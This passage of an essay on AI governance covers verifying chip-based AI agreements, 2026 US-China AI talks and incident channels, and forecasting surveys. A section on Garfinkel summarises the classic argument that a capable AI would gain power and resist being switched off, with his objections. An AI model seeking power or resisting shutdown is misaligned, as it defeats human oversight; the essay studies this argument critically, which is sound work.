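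Some researchers reply that inspectors should look at the hardware. Hatz describes a 2023 study of nuclear arms control by Mauricio Baker, who argued that verifying AI agreements could become no harder than problems states have already handled. This would require inspectors to concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and governments to develop the methods before they need them. Girish Sastry and colleagues add that advanced chips, unlike data or algorithms, are physical objects that come from a small number of suppliers. Hickey concludes from a Cold War missile treaty that verification is easier if engineers make permitted systems technically distinguishable from forbidden ones.

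Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to find, and controlling them does less good once someone has released a trained model's weights. But checking hardware could ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because counting chips should reveal much less than inspecting the models that run on them. And satellites can already see many of the largest data centres. Verification therefore looks difficult but not hopeless, at least while the most capable models need very large numbers of chips.

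A state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if it expects its rival to benefit more and to use the difference against it. Better inspection would not remove this problem of relative gains. Dafoe called it foolish to squabble over relative gains if this made safe development less likely. His argument should persuade a government that expects a catastrophe, but not one that mainly expects to lose its lead.

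This worry may be greater for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Once a state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security, so the superpowers could eventually accept limits on their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful, so AI rivals might always have something to gain from going further.

Mistrust can also prevent governments from discussing the same problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the first official American-Chinese talks on AI, which were held in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

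The Carnegie Endowment opposes any deal that would trade chips for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. A chips-for-safety deal resembles the exchange of technology for restraint in Stafford and Trager's model. American opposition to it suggests that such a pact would struggle to win support in the United States, even if the model's account of the incentives is correct.

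### Talks between the United States and China in 2026

The two governments have since agreed on smaller things. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI.

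In September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. A few days later China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

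Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a separate AI dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue was still pending on 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

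None of these steps limits what either country may build. That probably made them easier to accept, since a state loses little by joining a warning system that its rival fails to use. But a government that sends a warning admits a problem with one of its country's models and may reveal how the model works. Without an agreed definition of a serious incident, each side could easily decide that its own problems did not qualify.

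The plan to keep models from non-state actors resembles the NPT more than the Baruch Plan, because it restricts others and leaves the two leading powers free to compete. The nuclear record suggests that rivals find it easier to restrict others than themselves. Bessent also left chip controls out of his proposal, which avoided but did not resolve the dispute that had divided the two sides in Geneva.

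## Can political science study AI systems that do not yet exist?

Anyone who predicts whether the United States and China will limit advanced AI has to rely on evidence from treaties about bombs, missiles and trade, because no great powers have yet agreed to such limits. Political scientists usually want more direct evidence, and their leading journals favour studies that show that one thing caused another. If a government chooses by lottery which villages get a new court, a researcher can compare villages with and without one, and a large difference in crime probably comes from the court. Researchers cannot make such a comparison for a race to build superintelligence, because they cannot rerun history with less rivalry.

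Dafoe saw a similar mismatch before he worked on AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says scholars in his Cornell department used the tools of ethnography and sociology, which he found "not well suited" to large patterns, such as the steady growth in computing power over decades. He thinks they were wrong to dismiss claims about such patterns while pursuing questions their methods could answer, and he regrets that historians of technology have since done so little on the larger questions.

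His complaint seems fair, but it does not show that any method can answer those questions. He later worked on statistics and causal inference, so he knew how demanding the stricter standards were.

### The case for staying close to the evidence

Sceptics can argue that there are no cases to study, since no AI system has given a state decisive strategic advantage and no treaty on advanced AI has collapsed. Writers use analogies instead, and they can choose one that fits what they already believe, such as the atomic bomb if they fear a race or electricity if they expect slow change. Many of the claims are also hard to test, because if a predicted catastrophe does not happen, the person who predicted it can say that the warnings worked or that it is still coming.

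Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks much of this debate misunderstands what AI is. In a 2025 article in *Science*, he and three co-authors argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, which help people use information that others have produced. They compared the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which social scientists have long studied. On this view, scholars already have plenty of relevant evidence. The comparison is less useful for AI agents that can break into a computer network by themselves, since print and markets do nothing similar.

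Narayanan and Kapoor distrust forecasts for a more technical reason. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they tend to define milestones by narrow skills. The forecasting site Metaculus defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and its users gave a 95 per cent chance of reaching it by 2040. But an AI could do well on those exams without being able to replace professional workers. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity, meaning that a test may not measure what its designers want it to measure. The problem is worse in international relations, where nobody has a test for decisive strategic advantage.

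Kapoor came to these doubts partly through political science. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he and Narayanan found major flaws in research on predicting civil wars. The main one was leakage, in which a model's results look good because it had information it would not have in real use. After they corrected for this, complex models predicted civil wars no better than much older statistical methods. A medical tool from the company Epic failed for the same reason. It seemed to predict sepsis accurately, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases.

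They also think chance limits how well anyone can predict some events. They expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and *Prospect* reports that they are similarly doubtful about AI predicting revolutions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends resilience, meaning institutions that can respond quickly to surprises, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

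This is a good argument against precise forecasts, but a weaker one against the work IR scholars do. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics. Resilience also requires some imagination, since a government has to decide which surprises to prepare for.

### The case for starting before the data arrive

Waiting for data on AI catastrophes can take a very long time, and if a catastrophe provides the data sooner, it will be too late to prevent it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year. Even if that chance were 26 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of ten years passing without one. By the usual statistical standard, ten years without a catastrophe would therefore only just rule out an annual risk that high. By the same standard, the 80 years without a nuclear war after 1945 rule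 out only annual risks above about 3.7 per cent.

People close to a technology can also fail to see how near it is. Dafoe's research agenda cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers built their first aeroplane two years later.

International relations has a precedent for reasoning about events that have not happened. Starting in 1946, Bernard Brodie, and later Thomas Schelling, worked out how nuclear powers might deter one another, although no two had ever fought a nuclear war. Governments used ideas like theirs to justify building forces that could survive a first strike. Scholars who accept deterrence theory cannot reasonably reject work on advanced AI just because such AI does not yet exist.

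But deterrence theory also shows what this kind of reasoning can miss, because much of it assumed that governments had firm control of their weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan went through military records and found many accidents and false alarms. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm then rang at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Although there had been no accidental nuclear war to observe, Sagan could study near misses, and political scientists could do the same with AI incidents if companies and governments disclosed enough about them.

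The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should plan without waiting for agreed probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even though they disagree about how likely it is. Governments could similarly prepare for several AI scenarios without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, and decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But no government can prepare equally for everything, so planners still need at least rough probabilities to judge which scenarios deserve the most money.

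### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments

Some of the most careful criticism of arguments about future AI came from inside the field. In a 2020 interview, Ben Garfinkel questioned the classic case for existential risk made by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In outline, they argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to gain power and resist being switched off. If its abilities grew suddenly, they argued, people would have no chance to correct a mistake in its goals.

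Garfinkel doubted each step. The fact that most possible goals are dangerous is weak evidence of what goals AI will actually have, because engineers do not choose them at random. Most ways of assembling an aircraft's parts would produce something that crashes, yet airliners are very safe. He also thought engineers usually improve a system's abilities and its goals together. A household robot that cleans quickly but smashes the furniture is not much use, so its makers have a reason to fix its behaviour before making it more powerful. And if abilities grow gradually, people will probably notice problems in weaker systems first.

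Garfinkel still wanted more people to work on the risks of AI, and he did not conclude that AI was safe. But he complained that people had changed careers and given money because of arguments that few had examined in detail. This complaint also applies to the structural argument, since he had himself pointed out that nobody had written it up at length. His specific objections weaken the structural argument less, because engineers may know how to fix a robot's behaviour and still release the robot too early when a competitor is about to release one.

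### Surveys of AI researchers

Political scientists can't observe future AI, but they know how to measure what people expect. Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, both then in Yale's political science department, helped to run the best-known survey of AI researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The team invited all 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21 per cent) responded in May and June 2016. The invitation did not mention the topic, so that people with strong opinions about it would not be more likely to take part.

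The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken together, the researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of this within 9 years and 50 per cent within 45.

Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves, which can hide wide disagreement. If half the researchers gave a 90 per cent chance by a given year and the other half gave 10 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent, which none of them believed. In the survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74.

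Later surveys repeated the question with small changes:

| Survey | Who took part | Year with a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI researchers, including some from the 2016 survey | 2060 |
| 2022 | About 700 authors from the same two conferences | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six conferences and journals | 2047 |

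*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes the 2019 survey, which also questioned some of the original participants again. Their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The big shift in forecasts came between 2022 and 2023, around the release of ChatGPT.

The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half the participants for the years in which the chance would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the other half for the chance within a given number of years. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but the 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first and 34 with the second. Participants also gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but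 every occupation only by 2116, although occupations consist mostly of tasks.

Neither survey report presented the researchers polled as reliable forecasters. The 2017 paper cites Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, who predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. Dafoe warned in his agenda that the participants were not known to be good at judging probabilities and were not experts on AI's overall development. The surveys are more useful as a record of how opinion changed, because the questions stayed nearly the same. A policymaker could learn from them that experts had become much less confident that human-level AI was far away, but should not have planned around the forecast date of 2047.

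### What the American public expected

The Center for the Governance of AI treated public opinion as one of its main subjects, along with international security and law. In January 2019 it published *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, by Zhang and Dafoe, based on a survey of 2,000 American adults that the polling company YouGov conducted in June 2018.

After reading a short explanation of AI, 41 per cent of respondents supported developing it and 22 per cent opposed it. Support was higher among men, richer people and those with more education. Eighty-two per cent agreed that people should manage AI and robots carefully. When asked about machines that could do almost all economically important work better than a typical person, 34 per cent expected the effects to be harmful and 26 per cent expected them to be good. Twelve per cent thought the result could be extremely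 bad, possibly including human extinction.

Surveying the public about AI is ordinary political science, and it avoids most of the objections to forecasting because public opinion already exists. Politicians can use the results to learn what voters want, though people may change their minds once AI affects their jobs. The results provide little evidence of what AI will do. The median participant gave a 54 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028, far earlier than the researchers' 2061, though the public was given a definition that was easier to meet.

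### The Delphi study and interviews

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study published in June 2026, let experts revise their answers over three rounds from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. They rated 24 risks, but gave probabilities only for those they knew about. For each of those, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

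The highest level, catastrophic harm, included more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing harm on that scale if governments and companies carried on as before. They estimated the chance at 16.6 per cent for competitive dynamics, the study's term for races between companies or states, and 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. With practical, affordable precautions, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to about 7 per cent.

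A single large hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage, so "catastrophic" here covers events far less serious than the ones Dafoe had in mind. The experts also did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. It would be 85 per cent if 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance, but the risks overlap and probably tend to occur together.

The study also warns that its participants were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. In forecasting research, specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme events than proven forecasters do.

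The fall from 16.6 to 7 per cent suggests that experts think governments could do a good deal about races, though the study described the precautions in one sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The results are more informative about why the experts disagreed. They disagreed about who was vulnerable partly because evidence was missing, which research could fix. Their disagreement about who was responsible came from different views of blame, so more data would not settle it.

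Interviews can explain such differences better than ratings can. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. We cannot tell from interviews alone whether this is because they know more about what the systems can do or because they are more inclined to believe that their own work is about to transform the world.

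### Historical cases and war games

Scholars can study real events from history, but they still have to choose them well. Ding does this better than most in his work on industrial revolutions, because he looked at countries for which two theories predicted different results. Finding an example that fits one theory would have been much easier.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history that regulation can stop companies from competing by neglecting safety. It did so in clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and aviation by making companies bear the cost of accidents. They also compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and the best safety results, and it became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits.

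This evidence from observed cases usefully challenges the claim that caution is a disadvantage in competition. But four companies is a small sample, and Waymo may have succeeded for other reasons, such as having a rich parent company. The historical examples all involve a government with power over the companies, so they are encouraging about what the United States could do with its own AI developers but provide little evidence about a race between the United States and China.

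Researchers use war games to try to produce evidence about situations that have no historical precedent. They watch how players act in the roles of officials in an imagined crisis. In a RAND game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can reveal a problem that planners had overlooked, though not how often it would occur.

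Researchers can learn more by running a wargame repeatedly and changing one condition. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg did this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Players who lost a drone to enemy fire responded with less force than players who lost a crewed aircraft. This comes close to the kind of causal evidence political scientists prefer, although the players knew that nobody would die.

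War games work well for studying drones because drones' abilities are known. For superintelligence, the designer has to decide what the machine can do before the game starts. If the rules let it find every submarine, the game may show how frightened leaders would react, but it cannot test whether a machine could find them all. Formal models have the same limitation.

### Which forecasts events have overtaken

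Some of the forecasts can now be checked. In 2016, AI researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition by about 2050. They had the order wrong. When Grace and colleagues asked again in 2023, researchers still placed laundry folding in the future. AI improved at mathematics much faster than almost anyone expected.

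*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compares many recent forecasts with what happened. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records a similar mistake about programming.

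| Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium-type problem in about 2054 (AI researchers, 2024) | Apparently solved in September 2026, with formal validation still to come | Far too slow |
| AI scores 33 per cent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 (median expert) | A model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed | Far too slow |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Too slow |
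| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year | Too slow |
| AI has little effect on GDP and employment by now (most forecasters) | Little visible effect | Right so far |

Todd found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, though slightly. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he has some reason to want the sceptics to be wrong, but he also judged that about half of his own early forecasts were too slow.

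Participants in a survey of AI forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much public attention AI would get. The last error should interest political scientists because it concerns politics.

The people who expected rapid technical progress have mostly been right about technology, while Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor have so far been right that the wider economy would change slowly. These results are compatible because their theory predicts a long delay between better models and economic growth. Perry World House's dismissal of *AI 2027* as science fiction looks less convincing than it did, at least about the pace of research. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in that scenario, but this pace does not show whether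 its story of a contest between governments is realistic.

Forecasts of future AI capabilities are still unstable. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI able to replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive in 2027.

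The later change followed an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI caused most of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end the case for 2027 would be much weaker. If the estimate is right, there is also less reason to share Garfinkel's hope that gradual progress would leave time to correct mistakes, though an acceleration over months is still slower than the overnight jump he was criticising.

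IR scholars are mostly missing from these comparisons because they have made few forecasts precise enough to check. They could make more without predicting superintelligence. For example, they could forecast whether the United States or China will send a warning through the new incident channel before the end of 2027, or whether Anthropic will extend its 14-day wait before a law requires its rivals to wait too. Theories of cooperation and competition apply to both questions, and the answers should be clear within a year or two.
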